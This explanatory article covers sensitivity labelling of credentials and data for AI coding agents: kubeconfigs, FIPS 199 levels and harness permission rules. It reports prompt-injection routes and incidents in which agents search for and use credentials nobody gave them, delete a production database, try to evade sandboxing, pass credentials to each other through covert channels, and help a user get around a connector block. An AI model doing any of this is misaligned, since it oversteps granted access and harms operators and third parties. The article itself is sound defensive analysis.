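# Sensitivity classification of files and data for AI agents: protecting kubeconfigs, credential stores and personal data

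## What an agent can reach on a developer's or operator's machine

Sensitivity classification is the practice of marking files and other data by how much harm their disclosure or misuse could do. The program that runs an AI agent can act on these marks by refusing to open a file, asking a person first, or using a password on the agent's behalf without showing it to the agent. The practice matters most for agents that write code or operate servers, because they usually work under the account of the person who started them. That account gives them access to production keys, cloud logins, customer records and private mail, as well as the files the task needs.

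An *agent* here is a language model that acts through tools, together with the program that runs it. The model only produces text, and the program, called the *harness*, turns some of that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness as a loop that passes a request to the model, performs any actions the model's answer calls for, returns the results to the model, and repeats until the task is finished. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are widely used harnesses for programming.

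### From a sentence to a tool's output

Suppose an operator asks an agent to find out why the frontend keeps restarting on the development cluster. The cluster runs Kubernetes, a system that keeps applications running across a group of machines, and operators control it with kubectl, a command-line program.

The harness puts the operator's sentence into a request, along with its own standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools the model can call. The text the model receives at each step is its *context*. The model cannot run kubectl itself, so it replies with a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here, the call names the shell tool and supplies a command that lists the frontend's running copies. The harness allows or blocks the call, perhaps after asking the operator. If the call is allowed, the harness runs the command and adds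 the output to the conversation. The next request contains everything in the first one plus that output, and the model uses it to choose its next action, such as reading a log or opening a settings file.

An agent that uses a hosted model sends its context off the machine at every step. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists all user prompts and model outputs among the data that Claude Code sends over the network. Tool output must be sent too, because the model needs it to act on the result. In May 2026, Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial customers was 30 days, and some enterprises could choose zero retention. The period was five years for consumers who allowed training on their data. Claude Code also kept a plaintext transcript of each session on the user's disk, for 30 days by default.

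A password that a command happens to print can therefore end up in the context, in the provider's storage and in a local transcript. The harness also resends the password with each later request until it replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may still include the password. Running the model on one's own hardware removes the provider's copy but not the local transcript.

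### Three routes to the same file

An agent can get at a file through the harness's own file tools, through a shell command, or through an external tool server.

The file tools are functions such as "read", "edit" and "search" that run inside the harness process. The harness receives the path in the tool call before it opens anything.

A shell command starts a separate process, which can start others. If an agent runs `npm test`, the shell starts npm, npm starts the project's test scripts, and those scripts open whatever files they were written to open. It is therefore hard to tell from the command which files these processes will read.

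External tool servers are programs that give an agent more tools, such as ones for querying a database or searching a ticket system. Most harnesses connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* describes a host application that runs one or more clients, each of which connects to a server. Some servers are ordinary programs on the user's machine, often written by third parties, with access to files, code repositories or a database. Others run on the internet and provide access to a remote service. A remote server cannot open files on the laptop, but it receives whatever the model puts into the call. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not security-audit any MCP server.

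A control on one route can leave the others open. The University of Vermont's guide for staff and students, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, warns that the file tools and the shell reach the same files under different controls. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that access checks are built into individual tools rather than applied to the whole process, so a write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell.

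### Why every route carries the user's full rights

An operating system controls access to a file mostly by the account a process runs under, and a child process inherits its parent's account. The system therefore treats a shell command that the harness starts as the operator's own, and ordinary file permissions do not keep it out of the operator's files. On Linux, for example, Claude Code stores its own login tokens in a file with mode 0600, which prevents every other ordinary account from reading it. The agent's commands can still read the file because they run under the owner's account. Joshi gives the general rule that a process run by the same user, outside any sandbox, can read any file the user can.

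The term for this is *ambient authority*. A program with ambient authority can use all the rights around it without stating which right it is using or for whom. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the "confused deputy", which Norman Hardy described in 1988: a program that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" and cannot keep the two apart. According to the paper, a coding agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whatever document or tool description it last retrieved. Hardy's remedy was to have the requester pass the specific right along with the request, so that the program never has to fall back on its own rights. Agents on a developer's machine mostly start with all the rights available to them instead.

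Li and colleagues offer a historical explanation. Operating systems acquired their protections on the assumption that a running program may be hostile, while agent products treat the model as a cooperative component. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and judged 65 to be missing in agents, most of them protections, and only 11 to be present in equivalent form. They based these verdicts largely on documentation, source code and earlier papers. Their experiments covered 25 of the mechanisms and overturned two verdicts, so the exact count deserves less weight than the overall finding that agents lack many of these protections.

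The usual limits in agent harnesses leave much of this access in place. An approval prompt controls whether a command runs, but not what it can touch once it is running, and Anthropic says that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. Claude Code also has a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on shell commands, but it is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, the default settings let commands read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

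### What lies within reach

A *credential* is data that lets its holder authenticate, such as a password, token or private key. Credentials accumulate on developers' machines because each tool that connects to a remote service needs one, and most tools store theirs in a file in the home directory. The table lists common locations, but exact paths vary by tool and operating system.

| Kind of data | Typical place | What a holder can do with it |
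|---|---|---|
| SSH private keys | `~/.ssh` | Log in to servers, push code to repositories |
| Cloud credentials | `~/.aws/credentials` and similar files | Act in the cloud account, within that identity's permissions |
| Kubeconfig | `~/.kube/config` | Control one or more Kubernetes clusters |
| Package-registry tokens | `~/.npmrc`, the variable `NPM_TOKEN` | Publish packages that other people install |
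| Code-hosting tokens | `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`, the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Read private repositories, change code |
| Project secrets | `.env` files in the project folder | Open the application's database and paid services |
| Browser data | The browser's profile folder | Take over logged-in sessions, read history |
| Mail and documents | Mail folders, downloads, database exports | Learn about the owner and about third parties |
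| The agent's own records | `~/.claude` and its equivalents | Read old sessions, including secrets they printed |

Some of these have extra protection. macOS asks for consent before a program opens certain mail and browser folders, and browsers often encrypt saved passwords. Others are hard to hide because the work depends on them. A `.env` file holds secrets but is also an ordinary part of the project, and hiding it may stop the application from starting and make its tests fail. Joshi treats hiding it as a choice with drawbacks either way, but he thinks a harness should hide login keys from every tool when they are stored in fixed places.

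A search of the disk would miss several credentials. Environment variables are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts, so a token that the operator set in a terminal before launching the agent reaches every command the agent runs, unless the harness removes it. The program ssh-agent (unrelated to AI agents) keeps unlocked keys in memory and signs login requests for any process that can connect to it, so a command can log in to a server without opening a key file. On a rented cloud machine, local processes may be able to get temporary credentials from a fixed network address called the metadata endpoint. An agent that runs inside a Kubernetes cluster may also find a credential already in place, because Kubernetes mounts the credentials of service accounts (identities for programs) into running applications.

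### Inside a kubeconfig

The operator's request about the frontend depends on a *kubeconfig*, one of the files in the table. It specifies which clusters Kubernetes clients contact and how they authenticate. Any file used this way is a kubeconfig, whatever its filename. Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* gives the default location as a file named `config` in the `.kube` folder of the home directory, but the `KUBECONFIG` environment variable can list other files, which kubectl merges. The dummy below follows the standard structure and contains no working credential.

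```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Config
clusters:
- name: development
  cluster:
    server: https://dev.example.com
    certificate-authority: dev-ca.crt
- name: production
  cluster:
    server: https://prod.example.com
    certificate-authority: prod-ca.crt
users:
- name: developer
  user:
    client-certificate-data: DUMMY-BASE64-CERTIFICATE
    client-key-data: DUMMY-BASE64-PRIVATE-KEY
- name: release-bot
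  user:
    token: DUMMY-BEARER-TOKEN
- name: operator
  user:
    exec:
      apiVersion: client.authentication.k8s.io/v1
      command: example-login-helper
      interactiveMode: IfAvailable
contexts:
- name: dev-frontend
  context:
    cluster: development
    namespace: frontend
    user: developer
- name: prod-release
  context:
    cluster: production
    namespace: frontend
    user: release-bot
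- name: prod-admin
  context:
    cluster: production
    namespace: default
    user: operator
current-context: dev-frontend
```

The `clusters` part holds addresses and the certificates the client uses to check that it has reached the genuine cluster. The `users` part holds identities and the credentials that prove them. Kubernetes' *Configure Access to Multiple Clusters* defines a *context* in this file as a combination of cluster, user and namespace (a named subdivision of a cluster). It is unrelated to a model's context. With `dev-frontend` as the current context, kubectl contacts the development cluster as `developer` and works in the `frontend` namespace.

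Each of the three users authenticates differently. For `developer`, the file embeds a client certificate and the private key needed to use it. The key is only Base64-encoded, so anyone who can read the file can decode it. For `release-bot`, the file contains a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. For `operator`, the file contains no secret, only the name of a helper program that kubectl runs when it needs to log in and that prints a credential for it to use. Kubernetes' *KEP-541*, the design proposal for this mechanism, justifies it on the grounds that credentials written into kubeconfig fields are static and somebody has to provision them.

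The sensitivity of a kubeconfig varies from file to file and can depend on what is stored outside it. According to Kubernetes' field reference, *kubeconfig (v1)*, `client-key` and `tokenFile` hold paths to a key and a token stored elsewhere, so a kubeconfig that uses them looks harmless even though it points to secrets. A file with only a helper entry reveals no secret when read, but any process that can run the helper under the operator's account may still obtain a login. The file also doesn't show how much access a credential grants, because the cluster decides that. Kubernetes provides a separate command, `kubectl auth whoami`, because users cannot always tell which identity they will have after logging in.

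Writing to a kubeconfig is also dangerous because an entry can name a program to run. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a malicious kubeconfig can execute code, and advises inspecting an untrusted one as you would a shell script.

The agent needs only the `developer` entry for the frontend problem. kubectl can print just the part of the configuration that belongs to the current kubectl context. If the agent instead opens the raw file, for example to look up the cluster's address, it also reads the production token into its context window.

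### Two causes of unwanted access

That last case involves no attacker. The agent simply read more than its task required. The same thing happens when it searches the whole home directory for a setting and the results include a line from a credential file, or when it prints all environment variables to check one. Agents are more likely to overstep when they meet an obstacle. If the `developer` identity may not read the frontend's logs, and the model has a file that lists two other identities, trying one of them can look like ordinary troubleshooting. Joshi notes that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds, and advises harness builders to tell the model who refused and, for firm prohibitions, that it must not look for a way around them.

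The other cause is *prompt injection*, in which someone puts text in material the agent reads in order to redirect what the agent does. The attacker needs no access to the machine. Hegelich and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Greshake and colleagues that placing instructions in data a model-based application is likely to retrieve is enough. A web page, a bug report or a file in a downloaded repository can carry these instructions, and so can the frontend's logs if they record text that visitors sent to the site. The attack works because the system prompt, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart, according to Li and colleagues. Harness makers have added safeguards, but Anthropic concedes that no system is completely immune.

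An overeager agent and one hijacked by an attacker may leave identical log entries, with the same tool call, path and account. The overeager agent reads files that happen to be near its task, and any secret in them usually goes no further than the model's context, the provider and the transcript. An attacker chooses files for their value and needs a way to send them out. Anthropic gives the example of a compromised agent that could send away stolen SSH keys if nothing restricts its network access. An instruction such as "Do not touch production" may well restrain an overeager model, but under prompt injection it competes with the attacker's text.

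Both causes can operate in one session. If a broad search puts a key into the context, and the harness has not cleared it by the time the agent opens a malicious web page, text injected by that page can make the agent leak the key without opening any file.

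## Reading, disclosing and using a credential: three kinds of exposure

When the agent in the frontend example opens the raw kubeconfig, the production token enters its context. The agent could also paste the token into a public bug report or log in to the production cluster with it. These three events do different damage and need different repairs, though many reports would call them all leaks.

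An agent *reads* a credential when the credential's text enters the model's context. If the model is hosted, the text also reaches the provider. A program can open the file without the agent reading the credential. For example, kubectl opens the kubeconfig every time it runs, but the model receives only what kubectl prints.

*Disclosure* happens when the credential reaches a place where unauthorized people can see it, such as a build log, a commit (a saved change in a code repository), a comment or a public file. Sending a credential to the provider of a hosted model is a borderline case. A company may accept that a provider it has approved receives some secrets, while one that has not approved the provider may regard every read as a disclosure. Here, a copy that only the provider holds counts as a read.

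*Use* means the agent authenticates with the credential. Legitimate use is routine, so use is an exposure only when nobody authorized to grant the credential gave it to the agent for that purpose.

An agent can read, disclose or use a credential without doing the other two. An agent that commits a whole project folder can publish a `.env` file that the model never read. An agent that runs kubectl with the wrong context uses a production credential without reading it. An agent can also read a key in passing without disclosing or using it.

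### What rotation repairs

The usual response to an exposed credential is to rotate it, which means issuing a new one and making the old one stop working.

| Event | Harm | What rotation repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The provider and the local transcript hold a copy, and the model may repeat or use the credential later | Nearly everything, unless the agent reads the replacement too |
| Disclosure | Anyone who finds the credential can log in with it | Future access, but not what a finder has already done |
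| Use | The service does what the agent asks, within the credential's permissions | Further use, but not the effects of earlier use |

Rotating a password makes old copies of it useless but doesn't protect the other data in the file. For example, a database export that contains a password may also contain customers' addresses, which can't be reissued.

After a disclosure, the owner also has to check the service's records for logins between the disclosure and the rotation. Deleting the comment or commit is not enough, because someone may already have copied the credential. Many owners never rotate the credential. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of the credentials the company had confirmed as working in 2022, over 64% still worked when retested in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it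 benefits if the problem looks large, but its explanation is plausible: teams copy a credential into build systems, repositories and container images, then leave it alone for fear of breaking something.

Access gained by using a credential can continue after the credential is rotated. An agent or intruder that logs in with a token may create a second token or a new account, and rotating the original token may leave either in place.

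Some credentials are also awkward to rotate. The `developer` identity in the example kubeconfig logs in with a client certificate, and Kubernetes cannot revoke a single client certificate before it expires. The operator has to remove that identity's permissions or replace the certificate authority, which affects everyone else whose certificate that authority signed.

### Ten reads of one file

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents that NordLayer, a network-security vendor, observed through its monitoring product AI Scout. The article does not name the companies involved, and the account comes from the vendor alone.

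In one incident, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, which hosts code repositories. The same file held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an external AI service. Later, while working on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which contained more passwords. It then told the engineer, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and recommended rotating them.

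The incident consists of reads, despite the word the assistant chose for it. TechRadar doesn't mention any outsider seeing the passwords or anyone logging in with them. Rotating every credential in the file would therefore have repaired most of the damage, but only once the reads had stopped. If an administrator had changed the production passwords after the fourth session, the assistant would have sent the new ones to the provider in the fifth.

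Vakaris Noreika, a security expert at NordLayer, attributes this kind of repetition partly to agents not retaining rules between sessions. He may be right, but better memory would not have been enough here, because the project's instructions still directed the assistant to the file. The more direct fix is to store the GitLab token separately from the other credentials.

The other incident involved an employee who wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation platform. The company's MCP connection appeared to block access to them. The employee asked whether a new API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The idea came from the employee, although TechRadar's headline was about agents that "got around corporate protections". No existing credential leaked. The exposure came from using a new one, created to avoid a restriction,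 and the fix is to revoke that token and decide whether the employee should have access to the pages.

### What "leak" means in the agent-skills study

A larger study shows how much depends on the definition. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that were on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, on 12 February 2026. A *skill* is an agent add-on that combines written instructions for the model with scripts the agent can run.

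The researchers first searched the skills' text and code for terms associated with credentials. In the code, they then looked for places that passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or sends data. In the text, they looked for instructions to handle credentials, and for wording typical of prompt injection or of attempts to trick people into revealing a password. This left 3,156 candidates. They ran each one under Claude Code in an isolated container with dummy credentials, marked so that any copy could be traced to a particular skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material that contained an injected instruction.

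In these runs, 1,427 skills behaved suspiciously. Three reviewers compared each one's behaviour with its documentation. They cleared 907 because sending the credential was both declared and necessary. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, had what the researchers call credential leakage. The reviewers attributed 437 of these to carelessness and 83 to malicious intent.

Chen and colleagues define leakage as exposure to any recipient or channel that the skill's stated function neither declares nor requires. The model's context can be such a channel, so their leaks include reads. In fact, most of the affected skills have this problem:

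| Route | Affected skills (of 520) | Kind of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output that the harness passes to the model | 394 | Read |
| Credentials in published source code | 54 | Disclosure by the developer |
| Unprotected configuration or temporary files | 43 | Depends on who can open the file |
| Sent to an attacker's server | 68 | Disclosure |

The routes overlap because one skill can leak in several ways. The source code row leaves out skills that had a credential in their code but also leaked during a run. With those included, 107 skills contained hardcoded credentials.

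The printed output mostly comes from debugging. A developer adds a line that prints a token to check that a login works, then forgets to remove the line. This does little harm on the developer's screen, but when an agent runs the script, the token enters the agent's context. Such exposures made up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills.

The researchers use "exploitable" broadly, applying it to the 466 of 520 skills that leaked through at least one channel while running. If a credential has only reached the context, an outsider still needs a way to get it out, such as prompt injection. The tests show that this can work, since 237 skills exposed credentials under injected instructions but did not do so consistently in ordinary runs. The study did not measure how often anyone uses a leaked credential to log in.

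The paper shows why deleting a published credential is not enough. After the researchers reported the problem, developers removed hardcoded credentials from their repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies made by other people. The paper is inconsistent about the scale of the clean-up, describing removal from all 107 repositories but also giving a remediation rate of 91.6%.

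The 3.1% is a share of published skills on one marketplace. It cannot be converted into a share of agent sessions, since some skills have many users and others may have none. It may also be too low for the marketplace itself, because the researchers excluded skills that matched none of their search terms, and their code analysis did not follow a credential once a script had copied it into another variable.

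### From an approved read to a public comment

A read can become a disclosure even when every step looks harmless. Many software projects automatically run an agent on each pull request (a proposed change to the code), and on a public project, strangers can usually submit one. The agent reads the proposal, runs commands and posts its findings publicly, often before a person has looked at any of it.

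Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* covers tests of such pipelines by Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee. He ran the tests, which became public in July 2026, on the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only Anthropic's pipeline reportedly leaked secrets. In Google's Gemini CLI, the harness failed to enforce a restriction the operator had configured. With OpenAI's Codex CLI, one stage of a workflow could leave data that a later stage trusted.

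Meged attributes the underlying fault to how the harness combined its decisions, with prompt injection serving only to deliver the attack. The harness approved a command because the command looked safe, and a later step published the output by default. A read-only command is low-risk if its output stays in a private session, but it discloses whatever it reads if the output becomes a public comment.

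Anthropic paid Meged for his findings and fixed each one, but he kept finding more. The last route he describes needed no connection to an attacker's server, no file writes and no log entries. This is one researcher's account, and his company builds agents for security testing. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) summarises a similar incident from 2026, in which a crafted pull-request title redirected several coding agents in automated pipelines, and they leaked repository secrets through the code-hosting service itself. Blocking unknown network addresses would not have stopped the leak, because the agents needed that service to do their work.

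Rotation can come late in such cases. In Help Net Security's example, the maintainer reads the exchange the next morning, so the secret could have been public all night.

People also disclose agents' working files without any attack. OpenClaw is a personal-assistant agent that became popular in January 2026. Within days, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces, including Kubernetes credentials with full access to a fintech startup's cluster. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports secrets in published Claude Code settings files, where the harness had saved them as part of commands that users approved.

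### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

The Kubernetes credentials in the OpenClaw case could have given a stranger control of a cluster. At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, the agent itself caused damage using a credential it had found.

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test software before release. It ran into a credential mismatch, searched unrelated files and found a token for Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It used the token to delete, in nine seconds, a storage volume holding production data and recent backups.

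The company's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes him as saying that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete production volumes, and that his company would not have stored it if it had been warned. A person classifying the file by the token's purpose would probably have given it a low label, even though the token's permissions called for a very high one.

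No outsider needed to see the token for this to happen. Rotating it afterwards would have prevented another deletion but not restored any data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the data was eventually recovered. It also advises caution about the details, because some come from the chatbot's explanation of what it did.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour from the same model in its own offices. Claudius Papirus recounts two episodes in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the model's *system card*, which is the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. In one, someone asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched the system, found another person's access token and used that instead of asking. In the other, the model needed an internal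 knowledge base for which it had no tool. It found a token for the messaging service Slack and used it to send a message to a bot. In both cases, the model read and used a credential with no attacker involved.

The *System Card* for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier versions of the model searched more deliberately for credentials and tried to get around sandboxing and raise their own permissions, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News. In several cases they reached resources that Anthropic had intentionally withheld, including credentials for messaging services and source control. The passage concerns earlier versions, so it does not establish how often the finished model does this.

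In tests at other organisations, agents used credentials that other agents had disclosed. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent created a GitHub account and published its own access token in a public file. Agents in separate test runs later found the token and used the account. CovertSwarm, another security company, writes that OpenAI's test agents exchanged credentials and other information through messages in a shared package repository. OpenAI revoked the credentials that had spread, removed the messages and rebuilt the service, but within days the agents had built another channel.

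An agent can also gain access without reading a stored credential. Adaptive Security, also a vendor, reports that Anthropic's models reached systems at three outside organisations from a misconfigured test environment, partly by exploiting weak passwords. Two of the organisations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. Labelling files on the agent's machine does not prevent this, because an agent can guess a weak password.

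An agent can also expose private data by using a credential it is authorised to use. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan lists, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. Nobody had to steal or reveal the token, because the agent already had permission to use it. Rotating the token could not make the published content private again.

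### What counts of public leaks can measure

Most of these incidents would be missing from the best-known statistics on leaked credentials, which come from GitGuardian's scans of public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by about 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The total therefore reflects how much code people published as well as how carefully they handled secrets.

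GitGuardian also counted 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services, an increase of 81%. The figure does not show that AI agents leaked them. It includes model providers' keys that programmers typed into files by hand and published, and it excludes other secrets that agents published, such as database passwords.

The report's closest measure of agents is a comparison of commits, based on a line Claude Code can add to name Claude as co-author. In 2025, 3.2% of commits with this line leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly rate for Claude Code commits peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The yearly figure is slightly higher than the highest monthly one, which cannot be right if both cover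 the same commits, so the claim that Claude Code doubled the leak rate is only approximate.

Even an exact figure would not show who caused the leaks. The co-author line shows that Claude Code took part in a commit, but not whether the model wrote the secret, copied it from another file or left in place one the programmer had typed. Commits without the line may still contain an agent's work. From April, commits by Claude Code also had on average about twice as many lines as the others, although the gap had closed by the end of the year. A larger commit has more places where a secret could appear, whoever writes it. GitGuardian stresses that developers remain in control of what they commit and can ignore warnings.

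Chen and colleagues' finding about AI assistance has the same weakness. About 72% of the hardcoded credentials they found came from projects whose commit messages showed signs of AI-assisted development. Without the corresponding share for skills that leaked nothing, the figure does not show that AI assistance raised the risk of a leak.

A count of public commits misses private reads. It would not include the ten times that the assistant NordLayer observed sent a file full of passwords to an AI provider, and it would also miss the PocketOS deletion. Agents probably often have the chance to read secrets in private, since GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

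Shai-Hulud 2 was malicious code in npm packages that collected secrets from the computers where they were installed. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build outputs and tool caches. GitGuardian also found that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets. However, 59% of the machines were build servers rather than personal workstations, and all of them had installed a malicious package, so they are not a random sample of developers' computers.

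These figures show how much an agent could read on such machines. To measure how much agents actually read, researchers would need records of what entered the model's context across ordinary sessions. Such records exist in local transcripts and, for as long as providers retain them, in providers' systems. They would also show whether the model had received a credential before that credential appeared in a commit, which researchers can't tell from the commit alone.

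## What a sensitivity label states and what it triggers

Some of the reads in those transcripts would matter far more than others. A *sensitivity label* is a claim about how much harm a read could lead to. That claim can be wrong, as it would have been if PocketOS's Railway token had been labeled low.

A label also doesn't determine who may open the resource. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue and then to summarise it. Only commenting requires write access to the comment box, but the issue is equally sensitive during both tasks. Another of the paper's examples is a coding agent that needs an API key to upload a container image. The key stays sensitive even though the agent has permission to use it, and that permission should cover only the upload.

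Teams that record only the permission lose the reason for it. A file marked "agents may not read" might hold a production password, or it might be a huge generated file that wastes the model's context. Anyone who wants to make an exception needs to know which. Some schemes derive the permission from the label. The Bell-LaPadula rules from military computing, for example, compare a file's label with the reader's clearance.

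### The levels of FIPS 199

US federal agencies label most of their unclassified information on a scale from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, from the US standards institute, NIST. Companies may use the scale too. NIST lists no later revision. In early 2024, it invited comments on updating the companion guide that assigns levels to kinds of information, partly so that the guide would deal better with privacy.

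The scale covers three kinds of loss. A loss of *confidentiality* is unauthorized disclosure, a loss of *integrity* is unauthorized modification or destruction, and a loss of *availability* is a disruption of access or use. Each gets its own level:

| Level | Expected effect | Examples of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor financial loss, minor harm to people |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant financial loss, significant harm to people short of death or life-threatening injury |
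| High | Severe or catastrophic | Major financial loss, inability to perform a primary function, death or life-threatening injury |

Confidentiality can also be rated "not applicable". In one of the standard's examples, public information on a web server has this rating for confidentiality and is rated moderate for both integrity and availability.

A system takes the highest level of any information it holds, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The standard's example is a power plant whose control system contains sensor readings and routine office records. The readings have no confidentiality value but are high for integrity and availability, and the records are low for all three. The system therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because disclosing details of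 the control system could do damage.

The highest-value rule is too coarse to guide an agent when applied to a developer's whole laptop. One production key gives the laptop a high label, which is a good reason to encrypt the disk but doesn't help decide which files the agent may open. The rule is more useful within a single file. The example kubeconfig takes the level of its production token, but if the operator moves the `developer` entry to a separate file, that file can have a lower label.

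A credential's sensitivity level has to come from what it gives access to, because the string itself is meaningless until someone uses it. A footnote in FIPS 199 likewise requires password files and key-management information to be protected at the same level as the most sensitive user information on the system.

### Secrecy, power and the operation

Separate levels for integrity and availability distinguish credentials that would otherwise share a single "secret" label. A token that can only read a shop's orders puts their confidentiality at risk. An administrator's kubeconfig for the same shop also lets its holder change the orders or delete the whole service. If a read-only token can read passwords stored in the cluster, however, its holder can also access whatever those passwords protect.

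FIPS 199 has no separate value for how hard it is to recover from a compromise. Kubernetes' *KEP-4214*, a design proposal for the cluster set-up tool kubeadm, describes two administrator kubeconfigs that differ in this respect. If someone steals the credential in `admin.conf`, the owner can remove the rule that gives its group administrator rights. The credential in `super-admin.conf` bypasses the cluster's permission rules, so the owner has to replace the certificate authority. Both files would be rated high under FIPS 199, so it helps to note beside the label how to revoke the credential.

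An operation can also be dangerous when no sensitive file is involved, and file labels would not flag it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another incident, in which the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs.

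An agent can also perform a harmless operation, such as reading, on a sensitive bank record. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) therefore classifies tools separately by what they do, how sensitive their data is, and whether they affect other people, money or the physical world. Three people labelled 120 tools this way and agreed closely, with scores of 0.88 for actions and 0.89 for the other two dimensions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

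A language model did less well. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to tune its instructions, it matched the human label for the main action 90.0% of the time, but the label for data sensitivity only 77.8% of the time. When Yan simulated rules that each banned one type of action, the rules applied with the model's labels let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Yan concludes that the method is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

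### Eight files and their labels

In this example, a small online shop sells household goods. Its production cluster holds customer accounts and orders, while its test cluster holds invented data and takes an hour to rebuild. The table gives each credential the same levels as what it gives access to.

| Item | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public README | Not applicable | Low | Low | Anyone can read it already, and a bad edit is easy to correct |
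| Source code | Moderate | Moderate | Low | The code is private and a bad change could reach customers, but other copies exist |
| `.env.example` | Low | Low | Low | It contains placeholders where the real secrets would go |
| `.env` | Moderate | Moderate | Low | It opens a test database and a paid mail service that can write to customers |
| Test-cluster kubeconfig | Low | Low | Low | It opens invented data on a replaceable cluster |
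| Production kubeconfig | Moderate | High | High | Its holder can read customer records, alter orders and shut down the shop |
| SSH private key | Moderate | High | High | It opens the source code and the production servers |
| Customer export | Moderate | Low | Low | It contains names, addresses and orders, but the originals are in the database |

The production kubeconfig and the customer export have the same confidentiality level. The kubeconfig is more dangerous because of its power.

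Reasonable people could assign several of these labels differently. The export is moderate because a leak would probably cause significant harm but not endanger anyone's life. But if one customer is hiding from a violent former partner, a leaked address could endanger that customer's life, and both the export and the production kubeconfig become high for confidentiality.

The right label for the test kubeconfig depends on what the test cluster holds. If a developer copies production data into the cluster to reproduce a bug, the label rises to moderate, even though the file hasn't changed. The SSH key might deserve a lower label if a strong passphrase protects it. Someone who has seen colleagues paste real keys into `.env.example` might treat that file as moderate until they have checked it. Agents sometimes follow instructions they find in a README, so a cautious person could rate the README's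 integrity as moderate too.

### From label to response

A harness can *allow* a request, *ask* the user, *redact* the secret values and pass on the rest, or *deny* the request. Claude Code's permission rules cover allow, ask and deny. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a team denies every filename that starts with `.env`, it can't use an allow rule to let the agent read `.env.example`.

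The source code, `.env` and the customer export each have a highest level of moderate, but the harness should treat them differently when the agent is working on the operator's frontend problem. It should allow the agent to read the source code, which may contain the bug. It can redact the values in `.env`, since the names of the settings are usually enough to show that one is missing. It should deny access to the export because the task has nothing to do with customers. If the operator later wants to find duplicate customer accounts, the harness could reasonably ask for approval to let the agent read the export.

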